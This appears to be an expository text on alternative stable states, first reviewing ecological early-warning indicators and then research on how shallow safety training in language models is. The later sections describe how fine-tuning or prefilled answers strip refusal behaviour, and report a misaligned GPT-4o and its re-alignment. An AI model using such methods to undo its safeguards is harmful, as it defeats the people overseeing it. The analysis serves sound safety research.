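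Results from shorter experiments are a reason not to relax the turnover rule. In an American grassland that had turned to shrubs under grazing, one fenced area still had shrubs after 20 years without cattle, but an area fenced for 39 years had returned to grass. The plants live for about four decades, so the 20-year result would have been inconclusive under the turnover rule but would have counted as a second stable state under a more lenient one. In Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands, managers removed fish to clear the water, and the lake stayed clear for six years before it began to turn murky again.

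Much of the objection also depends on reading "inconclusive" as "no". Schröder and colleagues place the burden of proof on whoever claims two states, but they see no reason to think that large, slow ecosystems are less likely to have them. The criteria restrict what an ecologist may claim to have shown, but a fisheries manager can still take the risk of an irreversible collapse seriously without proof, just as people insure their houses without knowing that there will be a fire. Similarly, six years of clear water may be worth paying for even if the clear state is temporary.

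When a system changes slowly, researchers can test a faster part directly and use models to connect it to the rest. Schmitt and colleagues did this at Moorea. *Turbinaria* plants live for less than a year, so 26 months was long enough to show that patches with and without the seaweed both persist. But the stripped patches had a turf of small algae rather than mature coral. The researchers regard this turf as a step toward a coral reef because coral larvae can settle on it, and other studies had found that *Turbinaria* suppresses their settlement. Corals can live for decades, and no one has watched those patches long enough to apply the turnover rule to coral.

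## Recovery rates, critical slowing down and flickering in ecology

To prove that a system has two stable states, experimenters have to push it hard, sweep its driver up and down, or set up several copies of it. Few people would agree to any of this for a working fishery or a city's reservoir. Ecologists have therefore looked for indirect signs that a stable state is weakening, either in how a system responds to a small push or in its natural fluctuations.

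The best-known sign that a stable state is about to vanish is critical slowing down, the fall of the recovery rate towards zero. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) traces the idea to physics research on magnets close to the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. Christian Wissel later applied it to systems such as populations.

### Why recovery slows near a fold

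Suppose a system follows dx/dt = r + x − x³ and rests at its upper stable state, x*. Someone then pushes it a short distance y away. Substituting x* + y for x gives

dy/dt = (r + x* − x*³) + (1 − 3x*²)y − 3x*y² − y³

The first bracket is zero because x* is a resting point. When y is small, y² and y³ are far smaller, so one can drop them. This leaves

dy/dt = −λy, where λ = 3x*² − 1

The displacement therefore shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the recovery rate. At r = 0, λ is 2.0 and the displacement halves in 0.35 time units. At r = −0.3, λ is about 0.86 and halving takes 0.81 units. At r = −0.38, just short of the fold, λ is about 0.19 and halving takes 3.7 units, and at the fold λ is zero.

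A graph of dx/dt against x shows why recovery slows as the stable state and the unstable point below it approach each other. The curve is zero at both points and positive between them, so a system pushed into that range moves back up to the stable state. As the points get closer, the hump between them gets lower and its sides get flatter. The slope at the stable state is −λ, where λ is the recovery rate, so λ falls as the curve flattens.

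The recovery rate falls most steeply near the fold. At r = −0.3, the driver has covered 78% of the distance from zero to the fold, and the system still recovers at 43% of its original rate. Close to the fold, the recovery rate shrinks in proportion to the square root of the remaining distance.

Slowing recovery is useful as a warning only if it starts early enough. In 2007 Egbert van Nes and Marten Scheffer examined six ecological models and found that recovery slowed noticeably while the threshold was still quite far away. Their appendix, *Technical Explanation of Slowing Down of Recovery Rates*, describes two common ways for a model to cross such a threshold, the fold and the transcritical bifurcation. In a transcritical bifurcation, a stable and an unstable resting point meet and swap stability, as when rising harvests drive a population to zero.

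### Reading recovery from natural fluctuations

Weather and chance births and deaths constantly disturb a lake, so its state fluctuates without any deliberate push. Suppose these random disturbances add σ² to the variance of x in each unit of time. The pull back towards the stable state removes variance at a rate of 2λ times the current variance. The two balance when the variance is σ²/(2λ), so a system that recovers more slowly fluctuates more widely.

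It also fluctuates more slowly. After one time unit, a fraction e^(−λ) of any displacement remains. This fraction is also the correlation between x now and x one unit later, called the lag-1 autocorrelation.

| Driver r | Recovery rate λ | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance | Distance to the edge of the basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.25σ² | 1.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.58σ² | 0.45 |
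| −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 2.6σ² | 0.11 |

Both indicators rise as the basin shrinks, and computing them requires only a long record of x. But variance depends on the noise as well as on the recovery rate. If storms become more violent and σ doubles, the variance quadruples even though the lake is as stable as before. Autocorrelation doesn't depend on the noise's strength, but it rises if the noise becomes more persistent, for example when droughts start to last for years.

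The record also has to be long. With 200 measurements, the standard error of the autocorrelation is about 0.07, so a rise from 0.14 to 0.43 is easy to detect. With 20 measurements before and 20 after, the standard error of the difference is 0.30, about as large as the 0.29 rise itself. Many ecological records have only one or two samples a year.

The formulas in the table also assume the noise is weak enough to keep the system near its resting point. With σ = 0.05 at r = −0.38, they give a typical fluctuation of 0.08, but the edge of the basin is only 0.11 away. Noise would soon push the system out of the basin, before the driver reached the fold.

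### Slowing down in the laboratory

*Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (Veraart, Faassen and colleagues, 2012) tested the prediction on self-shading cyanobacteria like those described earlier, which collapse above a critical light level. The researchers raised the light over about a month, disturbed the culture slightly along the way and tracked how strongly it blocked light. As the culture approached the critical level, recovery slowed over a wide range of conditions, and autocorrelation in its small natural fluctuations rose. Faassen and colleagues later saw such cells adapt to bright light, but adaptation should speed up recovery, so it is unlikely to explain the slowing. Veraart and colleagues suggest using the method to rank systems from resilient to fragile. They do not think it can predict when a collapse will come, because chance plays too large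 a part.

*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012), by Lei Dai and colleagues, reports a fuller test in yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls and share the resulting sugar, so a population that is too sparse starves. After each growth cycle, the researchers moved a fraction of the culture into fresh medium. If they moved a moderate fraction, the population thrived or died out depending on its density. If they moved too little, it always died out.

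They mapped the stable population size and the minimum size needed for survival at many dilution levels. A later reanalysis, *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, puts the tipping point at a dilution of 1 in 1,600. Near that point, fluctuations in population density became larger and lasted longer, and the cultures were less likely to survive a large disturbance. In a commentary on the experiment, Kardar (2013) notes that such cultures are good for testing indicators because they reproduce fast and can be grown in many copies, but that they lack the changing weather and many interacting species of a real ecosystem.

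The evidence for a second state in the yeast came from the map, which the researchers could draw only by starting cultures at different densities, as in the divergence test. From the fluctuations alone, they could have inferred that the thriving state was weakening, but not what state the yeast would enter after leaving it.

In *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015) then tested whether the indicators work equally well regardless of what is killing the yeast. They held the dilution of one group of cultures at 1 in 500 for four days, then raised it by 10% a day. For another group, they cut the sucrose by 20% a day. Both groups collapsed within a few weeks, while a third group under constant conditions showed no trend in either indicator.

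They measured the trends with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if an indicator rises at every step and about 0 if it has no trend. The size of the fluctuations relative to the mean rose clearly under both rising dilution (τ = 0.71) and falling sucrose (τ = 0.59). For the autocorrelation time, the other standard indicator, τ was only 0.27 and 0.09, and neither trend was statistically significant, even though this was a controlled experiment with replicate cultures.

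Slower recovery was also a weaker warning sign when sucrose fell. Dai and colleagues measured the distance between the stable population and the survival threshold, which is the width of the basin on the side where the population collapses. For the same narrowing of the basin, recovery slowed a great deal under dilution, less under lack of sucrose, and by an intermediate amount under salt stress.

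Recovery rates can be even more misleading when two drivers change together. Dai and colleagues found combinations of conditions under which one culture had the wider basin but another recovered faster. In the cubic equation, multiplying the right-hand side by 3 and lowering r from 0 to −0.3 raises the recovery rate from 2.0 to about 2.6 but cuts the distance to the basin's edge from 1 to 0.45. An observer relying on recovery rates would wrongly conclude that the system had become safer.

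Recovery experiments in the field can also differ from the derivation above, which concerns a small push to the whole system. *Evidence for 'critical slowing down' in seagrass* reports that patches cleared in a meadow on the coast of Mauritania recovered six times slower high on the shore, where low tide dries the plants out, than lower down. Patches of nine square meters low on the shore even recovered faster than patches of one square meter high up. But clearing a patch is a large push in a small place, and plants from the surrounding meadow can grow back into the gap. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances as an Indicator* (van de Leemput, Dakos and colleagues, 2017) uses models to show that recovery from local damage also slows as a landscape approaches collapse, though not strictly through critical slowing down. The seagrass result fits that account, but it would equally fit a meadow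 that grows slowly where conditions are bad and has no tipping point.

### Flickering

Weak noise moves a system around inside its basin, but strong noise can push it out. If the noise can also push it back, the system flickers, meaning it jumps repeatedly between two states.

To see how strong the noise has to be, picture the cubic equation as a ball rolling downhill on a landscape of height

V(x) = −rx − x²/2 + x⁴/4

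At r = 0, both valley floors lie 0.25 below the ridge between them. A standard approximation by the physicist Hendrik Kramers gives the average time T that noise needs to carry the ball over a ridge of height ΔV:

T ≈ (2π/√(ab)) × exp(2ΔV/σ²)

Here a and b are the curvatures of the landscape at the valley floor and the ridge. The exponential makes T very sensitive to the noise level σ. At r = 0, T is about 33 time units for σ = 0.5, about 13,000 for σ = 0.25, and about 10²² for σ = 0.1. An observer would see the first system flicker, might see the second jump once in a long study, and would never see the third jump.

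Flickering requires noise that is strong relative to the ridge's height above both valleys, so moving the system closer to the fold does not necessarily produce more of it. At r = −0.3, the ridge is only 0.025 above the upper valley, and noise of σ = 0.1 carries the system over it in about 1,300 time units. But the ridge is now 0.62 above the lower valley, and noise that weak will never bring the system back. The system therefore collapses once, somewhat early, and stays in the lower valley.

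Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer (2013), in *Flickering as an early warning signal*, compared the two kinds of approach in a simulated lake. The state variable was phosphorus in the water, the driver was phosphorus flowing in, and the feedback came from phosphorus released by the sediment. They used the previous section's model with the exponent p set to 8, which has two stable states when the inflow is between about 0.39 and 0.66. They raised the inflow from 0.25 to 0.75 over 2,000 time steps and repeated this 200 times at each noise level.

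Under weak noise, the lake stayed clear until it was very near the fold, and variance and autocorrelation rose on the way, as the theory predicts. Under noise five times as strong, the lake began flickering between its two states around step 800, when the inflow was only 0.45. Before that, the standard deviation had risen but autocorrelation had not changed. Both then rose steeply because the record now included long stays at two levels. An ecologist who saw only the indicators could easily mistake flickering for critical slowing down, or the reverse. Dakos and colleagues suspect that the smooth slowing seen in laboratories may be the exception in nature, since most real systems are noisy.

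They also used the jumps to look for the second state directly. A system spends most of its time near the bottoms of its valleys, so the negative logarithm of how often it visits each level is a rough estimate of the landscape. This estimate showed the murky state while the lake was still mostly clear, but only once the inflow was well inside the range where both states exist. It also showed many false valleys.

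Flickering comes closer than the other indicators to showing that a system has two stable states, because the system actually visits the second one. But a system with one stable state can behave very similarly if its driver fluctuates. In the earlier example, dx/dt = tanh(10r) − x, if r drifts slowly and randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, x spends about three quarters of its time above 0.9 or below −0.9 and passes quickly between the two ranges. This looks like flickering, but the jumps are only the system's response to changes in r. An observer can rule this out only by knowing that the driver stayed constant.

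### A whole lake and a sediment core

Stephen Carpenter and colleagues published the best-known field test in 2011. Over three years, they gradually added predatory fish to a lake to destabilize its food web and monitored a neighboring lake that they left alone. Warning signals appeared in the first lake more than a year before its food web had finished shifting. Dakos and colleagues point out that catches of small, plankton-eating fish also jumped briefly towards the later state about a year beforehand, which may have been flickering.

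The neighboring lake makes this evidence much stronger than an ordinary time series, because unusual weather would have shown up in both lakes. But the researchers treated only one lake. They also changed the number of predators in only one direction, so the experiment shows a warning before a large change but not whether the food web had two stable states under the same number of predators. The brief jumps are harder to interpret, since the number of fish caught can change when fish merely move around the lake.

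In 2012 Rong Wang and colleagues reconstructed the past of Lake Erhai in China from diatoms, algae whose glassy shells pile up in the sediment. They concluded that the lake changed state around 2001 after 10 to 30 years of flickering. Variance rose before the change, as expected, but autocorrelation fell. Dakos and colleagues attribute such a fall to widely spaced samples, which can miss how long the lake stayed in each state.

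Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013), in *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift*, reanalyzed the data and proposed that the flickering came from the way Wang's team had processed them. Wang and colleagues published a reply, but the dispute shows how much these records depend on choices made before anyone computes an indicator. Sediment is compressed as more settles on top, so deeper slices of the same thickness usually cover more years. Averaging over those extra years smooths out fluctuations, so variance can appear to grow towards the present even in a lake that has always fluctuated by the same amount.

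### Slowing before a smooth change

The most damaging objection to critical slowing down as a sign of two states came partly from the people who had promoted it. Dakos, Scheffer and van Nes are among the authors of Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*. They took a classic model of grazed vegetation,

dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − cV²/(V² + 1)

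where V is the amount of vegetation, c the grazing pressure and K the most vegetation the land can carry. At K = 10, rising grazing leads to a fold and a collapse. At K = 5.2, vegetation drops sharply but continuously. At K = 2, it declines smoothly and the system has one stable state at every grazing level. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the smooth one.

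In the smooth case with K = 2, the recovery rate is 1 without grazing, falls to 0.5 when c reaches 1, and rises again as grazing increases further. As c goes from 0 to 1, lag-1 autocorrelation therefore rises from 0.37 to 0.61 and the variance doubles. In the cubic equation, which has a fold, autocorrelation rises from 0.14 to 0.43 and the variance slightly more than doubles as r goes from 0 to −0.3. Nobody could tell from these figures which system was heading for a collapse.

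Why should a harmless system slow down? Write any one-variable system as dx/dt = f(x, r). If the driver rises by a small amount dr, it adds f_r dr to the right-hand side, where f_r is the direct effect of the driver. The resting point then moves until the pull back cancels this, which happens when

dx*/dr = f_r / λ

So a low recovery rate means the resting point responds strongly to the driver. In the cubic equation, f_r is 1, so the resting point moves by 0.5 units per unit of driver at r = 0 and by 5.3 at r = −0.38. A system whose feedback is too weak to create a second state also slows down where its response is steepest. In the model of plant cover with p = 2, the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.35.

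However, a steep response does not always come with slowing. In dx/dt = tanh(10r) − x, the steepness comes entirely from f_r, and the recovery rate is exactly 1 for every r. An observer who found an abrupt change without slowing could reasonably suspect a system like this, where the driver's effect is steep and feedback plays no part. The indicator is useful for this, but it can't distinguish strong feedback that leaves only one stable state from feedback strong enough to create two.

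Kéfi and colleagues also found rising variance and autocorrelation before two transitions where the recovery rate falls to zero without a fold. One is the transcritical bifurcation. For example, if grazers eat a fixed proportion c of the plants per unit time, the recovery rate is 1 − c, and it reaches zero as the last plants disappear. The other is the Hopf bifurcation, where a steady population starts to cycle. The state variable helps distinguish these two transitions from each other and from a fold. It declines visibly to zero before a transcritical bifurcation, shows fading oscillations before a Hopf bifurcation, and often changes very little before a fold.

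They answer their own objection by arguing that slowing is still a warning, because a system that recovers more and more slowly is becoming more sensitive to disturbance, and a manager may want to know this even if no collapse is coming. They also concede that existing indicators do not measure the distance to a transition and mean little without a baseline from the same system. Researchers have continued to look for an indicator specific to folds. *Proximity to explosive synchronization determines network collapse and recovery trajectories* repeats that slowing cannot distinguish the types of transition, and proposes a statistic for complex networks based on the shape of the autocorrelation function.

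### Collapses that give no warning

A false alarm costs money, but failing to detect a coming collapse may mean losing the fishery. In 2010 Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham used ecological models to show that regime shifts can come without any of the usual signals, particularly where the dynamics are chaotic. A chaotic population swings widely and irregularly even without outside disturbance, so it has no resting point to return to after a small displacement, and the derivation of λ, which assumes one, does not apply.

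*Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* describes collapses without warning signs in more orderly models, where the cause is an ordinary fold. The signs can be missing because recovery in a system with several variables slows in only one direction. Suppose a displacement in one combination of juvenile and adult fish shrinks at a rate λ that is falling to zero, while a displacement in another combination always shrinks at a rate of 2. If the surveys measure the second combination, or if the weather disturbs only that one, the record will show no slowing before the collapse. To choose the right measurement, the ecologist has to know a good deal about how the system will fail.

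Other collapses happen without the system approaching a fold. A single severe drought can push a system out of a wide basin. A driver can also rise too fast for the system to keep up, as in the simulated cyanobacteria that survived a slow increase in light but died in a fast one. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe cases of "critical speeding up", in which variance and autocorrelation fall before the transition. This can happen when a slow change narrows the basin without flattening its floor.

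Their review calls rising variance and autocorrelation necessary but not sufficient signs of an approaching transition. They are indeed not sufficient, but the review's own list of exceptions suggests that they are necessary only when the system approaches a fold slowly, under weak noise, and is measured in the right variable. The mathematics is secure under those conditions, but an ecologist watching an unfamiliar lake does not know whether they hold.

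### Records chosen because they collapsed

Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from records that people chose to study because they contained a dramatic change. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 why this is misleading. They simulated systems in which conditions never deteriorated, then computed the usual indicators only for the systems that had shifted to a different state by chance. The indicators gave false alarms more often than they should have. Boettiger and Hastings compared this to the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of the evidence given innocence with the chance of innocence given the evidence.

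To leave a basin by chance, a system needs a series of shocks in the same direction, and it has to pass through the region near the ridge, where the pull back is weak. The period just before the jump therefore contains unusually large and persistent departures, which raise variance and autocorrelation. Thousands of similar runs contained smaller excursions that ended in recovery, but researchers don't publish papers about lakes that fluctuated and recovered.

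Boettiger and Hastings note that experiments with replicates avoid the problem, because the researcher chooses the systems before knowing which will collapse. The yeast cultures were chosen this way, and so was Carpenter's lake, though that is a sample of one. The Erhai record drew interest because the lake had shifted, so the problem still applies to it.

### How common are the transitions?

Even an accurate indicator is of little use when the condition it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 monitored lakes are approaching a fold, and an indicator flags 80% of those and 10% of the others. It raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about one alarm in seven is correct.

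Large datasets suggest that folds may well be rare, or at least hard to find. In 2020 Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues pooled 36 meta-analyses covering more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change on natural communities. They seldom found a threshold beyond which the effects became disproportionately large. Usually the effects grew and varied more as the pressure increased. In 2023 Thomas Davidson and colleagues looked at chlorophyll in about 900 shallow lakes, the usual textbook example of alternative stable states, and found little sign of two states.

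Defenders of the theory have a fair answer to both. Hillebrand's team showed with simulated data that modest scatter can hide a real threshold. A survey of many lakes also mixes different depths, climates and histories, each of which may shift the position of the fold, so the pooled data could form one broad cloud even if every lake had two states. The surveys still weaken Scheffer and Carpenter's theoretical case for putting the burden of proof on doubters, because shallow lakes were supposed to be the easy example.

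O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the early warning indicators and the theory together on long plankton records from nine lakes. Many of the changes that ecologists had accepted as regime shifts did not look like critical transitions, and most of the indicators performed poorly, including a recent machine learning method. This is probably the most relevant result for long-term monitoring, because it concerns the kind of data that managers have. The indicators may have performed poorly because they missed transitions in noisy records, or because there were few critical transitions to detect.

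### What a small push cannot reach

Except for flickering, these indicators can't reveal whether a second stable state exists, no matter how much data there is. The recovery rate depends on the slope of dx/dt at the resting point, and variance and autocorrelation depend on that slope and the noise. Small fluctuations around the resting point never reach a second stable state some distance away. For example, dx/dt = x − x³ and dx/dt = −2(x − 1) both have a stable state at x = 1 and recover to it at a rate of 2, so under weak noise they produce practically the same record near that state. Only the first has another stable state, at x = −1.

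| Indicator | What it measures | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow recovery after a small push | A weak pull towards the present state | A smooth but steep response; slower growth in poor conditions |
| Rising autocorrelation | The same, if the noise keeps its character | More persistent weather; selection of records that collapsed |
| Rising variance | The same, if the noise keeps its strength | Stronger noise; uneven averaging of old samples |
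| Flickering | Repeated visits to two levels | A fluctuating driver acting on a system with one state |

Falling recovery rates can show that a state is losing stability if the observer has a baseline and has measured the right variable. To learn whether another stable state exists, the observer has to move the system to where that state might be, or start a copy there. The yeast researchers did this first, so they could interpret growing fluctuations as signs of an approaching collapse that they already knew was possible. Anyone looking for such signals in the training of a language model would likewise need to establish that another stable state exists before interpreting the signals as warnings of a shift to it.

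## The view that trained dispositions are shallow

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, uses trillions of tokens. Post-training, which gives the model its dispositions, can work with a few thousand examples. Some researchers conclude that post-training changes a model only slightly and that the change is easily undone. On this view, even a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests does not have a stable disposition to refuse.

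### A thousand examples of good style

The best-known version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model. Zhou and colleagues trained a pretrained model on 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with answers all in the style of a helpful assistant, and it learned to follow instructions well.

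Later work supported the claim about style but complicated the one about capabilities. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that a handful of examples gave models the right style for math problems, but accuracy kept rising as a power law with more examples. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) answer this objection in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* by making the hypothesis precise. They define a task's complexity for a given model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter. On a set of grade-school math problems, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (about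 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The last few points may need far more information, which would explain why accuracy kept rising in the earlier study.

These results concern capabilities, but *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also covers safety. It counts knowledge as superficial if a pretrained model can acquire it through changes to its last step alone, which turns activations into a score for each token. Such changes made the model's answers safe and free of toxic language, but did not bring it up to the aligned model's level on math or truthfulness. Safety therefore seems to be among the more superficial things that post-training teaches.

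But a short program for changing a disposition doesn't show that the disposition is unstable, because something can be easy to specify a change to and still be stable. A light switch, for example, takes one bit to flip and is stable in both positions.

### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined where in an answer safety training changes a model's predictions. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and, at each token of the answer, compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of its pretrained version. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the probabilities p and q are the same. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

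The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its pretrained version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers started the pretrained model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening cut Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught both models how a text that opens with a refusal usually continues, so safety training had little to do beyond making that opening likely.

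Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers do not write harmful answers that turn into refusals partway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, which concentrates the training signal on them. A safeguard that depends on a few tokens may also be easy to lose, and a little further fine-tuning, sometimes on harmless data, can weaken safety behavior.

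Different training can make the change deeper. Qi and colleagues did this with examples that start with harmful content and then return to a refusal. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, ordered the training examples from easy to hard, which extended the effect past the first few tokens and lowered the rate of harmful answers on unfamiliar test sets by 13.6 percentage points. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, the difference from the original model stays large throughout the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety alignment as "known to be shallow", but its method moves the difference to a passage in which the model assesses the request. This shallowness is therefore a common result of how developers train models, and they can change it.

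This kind of shallowness also concerns only one of the processes described earlier, text generation. Qi and colleagues call alignment deep if a model can recover from a harmful start to its answer, but a model that can do this won't necessarily recover during further training.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that shallowness is a property of training itself. They call language models elastic, meaning that the models tend to revert to their pretrained behavior under further fine-tuning. Formally, a model is elastic if some simple operation, using far less data than alignment did, returns it close to its state before alignment.

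Ji and colleagues treat training as compression. A model that gives the next token a probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as shortening the encoded data. They represent each dataset as a tree in which each path from the root is one possible answer, with its probability. They assume that a model learns the top levels of the tree perfectly and nothing below them, and that larger models learn more levels.

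A model trained on several datasets has to compress them jointly, with one set of probabilities. Let dataset 1 be the pretraining data, dataset 2 the alignment data and dataset 3 a small disturbance, with sizes n₁, n₂ and n₃. The model then gives each answer the weighted average of its probabilities in the three datasets:

P = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

According to the main theorem, as the disturbance grows, the model's fit to each of the two datasets worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size, up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data were a million times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would degrade roughly a million times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

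Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. A pull of force F stretches both, and

F = k₁Δl₁ = k₂Δl₂

where k is a spring's stiffness and Δl is how far it stretches. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness and loss of fit to stretching, so the small alignment dataset is the weak spring that gives way.

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into two effects. *Resistance* is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. *Rebound* is an aligned model's tendency to return to that distribution when fine-tuned in the opposite direction, and to return faster the more strongly it has been aligned.

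### A fast decline, then a slow one

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets and saved each model at three stages. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward) and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (backward). Backward training gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. The gaps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, and they report no error bars. All 27 would rarely favor the same direction by chance alone, though the comparisons share models and are not independent. But the two directions also use different target texts, so backward loss may have been lower because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

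The rebound experiment fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. A classifier measured the share of each model's output that was positive. This share started higher and fell faster in models trained on more positive reviews. It dropped quickly at first and then leveled off. An experiment on safe and unsafe answers showed the same pattern, as did a run that trained the models on negative reviews first.

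Both phases were more pronounced in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly later, and a 72-billion-parameter version also rebounded. More pretraining had a similar effect. When Ji and colleagues compared versions of TinyLlama saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens, the last rebounded most strongly.

On the elasticity account, the fast phase is rebound towards the pretrained distribution and the slow phase is resistance near it. However, any system with one stable state shows this pattern after its resting point shifts, moving quickly while it is far from the new point and slowly as it gets close. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which would steepen the first drop even without a pull from pretraining. On the elasticity account, the decline should slow at the pretrained model's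 score, while on the simpler account it should slow at the level of the new data.

The models with the most positive training fell fastest and ended below the others, so their curves crossed, which fits neither account well. In a system with a single state variable and a fixed driver, two curves that meet must stay together afterward, so they cannot cross. The earlier training must therefore have changed something that the share of positive text does not capture.

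### Do the theory's assumptions hold?

Some of Ji and colleagues' assumptions are harmless. They assume that every token is a 0 or a 1, but 17 binary digits can represent any token in a vocabulary of 128,000. Encoding tokens this way makes the tree deeper without changing what it describes. The assumption that the datasets are disjoint is also harmless, if it means only that they share no examples.

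The theorem also assumes that their contents are statistically independent, and this matters more. The average cost of encoding an answer from dataset i is Cᵢ = −Σ pᵢ log P. Adding a little of dataset 3 changes this cost at the rate

dCᵢ/dn₃ = (1 − Σ pᵢp₃/P) / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose dataset 3 contains only kinds of answer that already occur in the other two. Multiplying each rate by the size of its dataset and adding the results then gives

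n₁ dC₁/dn₃ + n₂ dC₂/dn₃ = 0

The changes are inversely proportional to dataset size, but they have opposite signs, so one dataset's fit gets worse while the other's improves. In the theorem, both get worse, a result the proof reaches by dropping a term from a denominator that is as large as the answer itself. If the three datasets were independent, the larger dataset would lose fit. If dataset 3 contained only answers found in neither of the others, both would lose fit at the same rate, whatever their sizes.

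Something close to the original claim holds in a small example. Suppose the responses comply in 90% of 1,000 pretraining examples of some request and refuse in 95% of 100 safety examples. Adding ten examples of compliance lengthens the encoding of the safety data by about 0.012 bits per answer and shortens that of the pretraining data by about 0.0012 bits per answer. The change is ten times as large for the safety data because that dataset is a tenth the size, as the theorem says, but its encoding gets longer only because the new examples contradict it and resemble the pretraining data.

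The same example shows a bigger problem. A model that jointly compressed these 1,100 examples would refuse only 18% of the time, but post-training routinely produces refusal rates close to 100%. Developers train on datasets one after another, and the most recent data influence the model far more than their share of the total would suggest. A defender could answer that pretraining contains few requests in chat format, so the safety data are not outnumbered among such requests. But then the size of the pretraining data no longer explains why alignment is fragile.

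Ji and colleagues also assume that answer probabilities follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters in every dataset, which they regard as their main theoretical limitation. Safety data are often much more uniform than web text, since refusals tend to sound alike. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models on four sets of safe answers that ranged from a fixed template to many different styles. Models trained on the more uniform sets lost their safety behavior faster, even from the same starting level. The theorem's assumption of identical parameters rules out this effect.

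### Rebound without a spring

Huang and colleagues derive how the share of aligned answers changes in a step of fine-tuning. In the simplest version of their result, the change at each token is proportional to

(a − b) · (p − π)

Here π is the model's current probability distribution over the next token, and p is the target distribution given by the training data. The vectors a and b are the model's next-token probabilities in answers that turn out aligned and misaligned, respectively. Huang and colleagues call the part with p the driving force and the part with −π the rebound force.

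The rebound force opposes whatever the model currently does most, so it pulls a mostly aligned model towards misalignment and a mostly misaligned one towards alignment. The pretrained distribution does not appear in it. The rebound force always acts alongside the other force, and the two cancel when the training data match what the model already produces (p = π). So, unlike a released spring, a model returns only when new data push it.

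Their experiments used pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, with three random seeds. Opposite fine-tuning quickly brought the models back to their baseline, however long the first round of training had lasted. Safety-trained models lost their safety, and models trained to be misaligned became aligned again within a few steps. Models with matching scores still relearned at different speeds, which a pull towards the pretrained distribution does not explain.

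In one of their tests, safety also declined when the later data were general instructions unrelated to safety, and it declined faster in models trained on uniform answers. This seems to show a return without an opposing push, but the researchers had fine-tuned every model on the same instruction dataset before the experiment, to teach it to follow instructions. That dataset had set the baseline, so a system with one stable state would be expected to return to that baseline when trained on the data again.

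### Bad dispositions are shallow too

If post-training changes a model only shallowly, a bad disposition should be as easy to remove as a good one. The clearest evidence is the OpenAI experiment described earlier, in which Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. They call this reversal emergent re-alignment. OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports 0% after 30 steps. Retraining on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 steps. Reversing nearly all of the misalignment took about 2% as much data as producing it.

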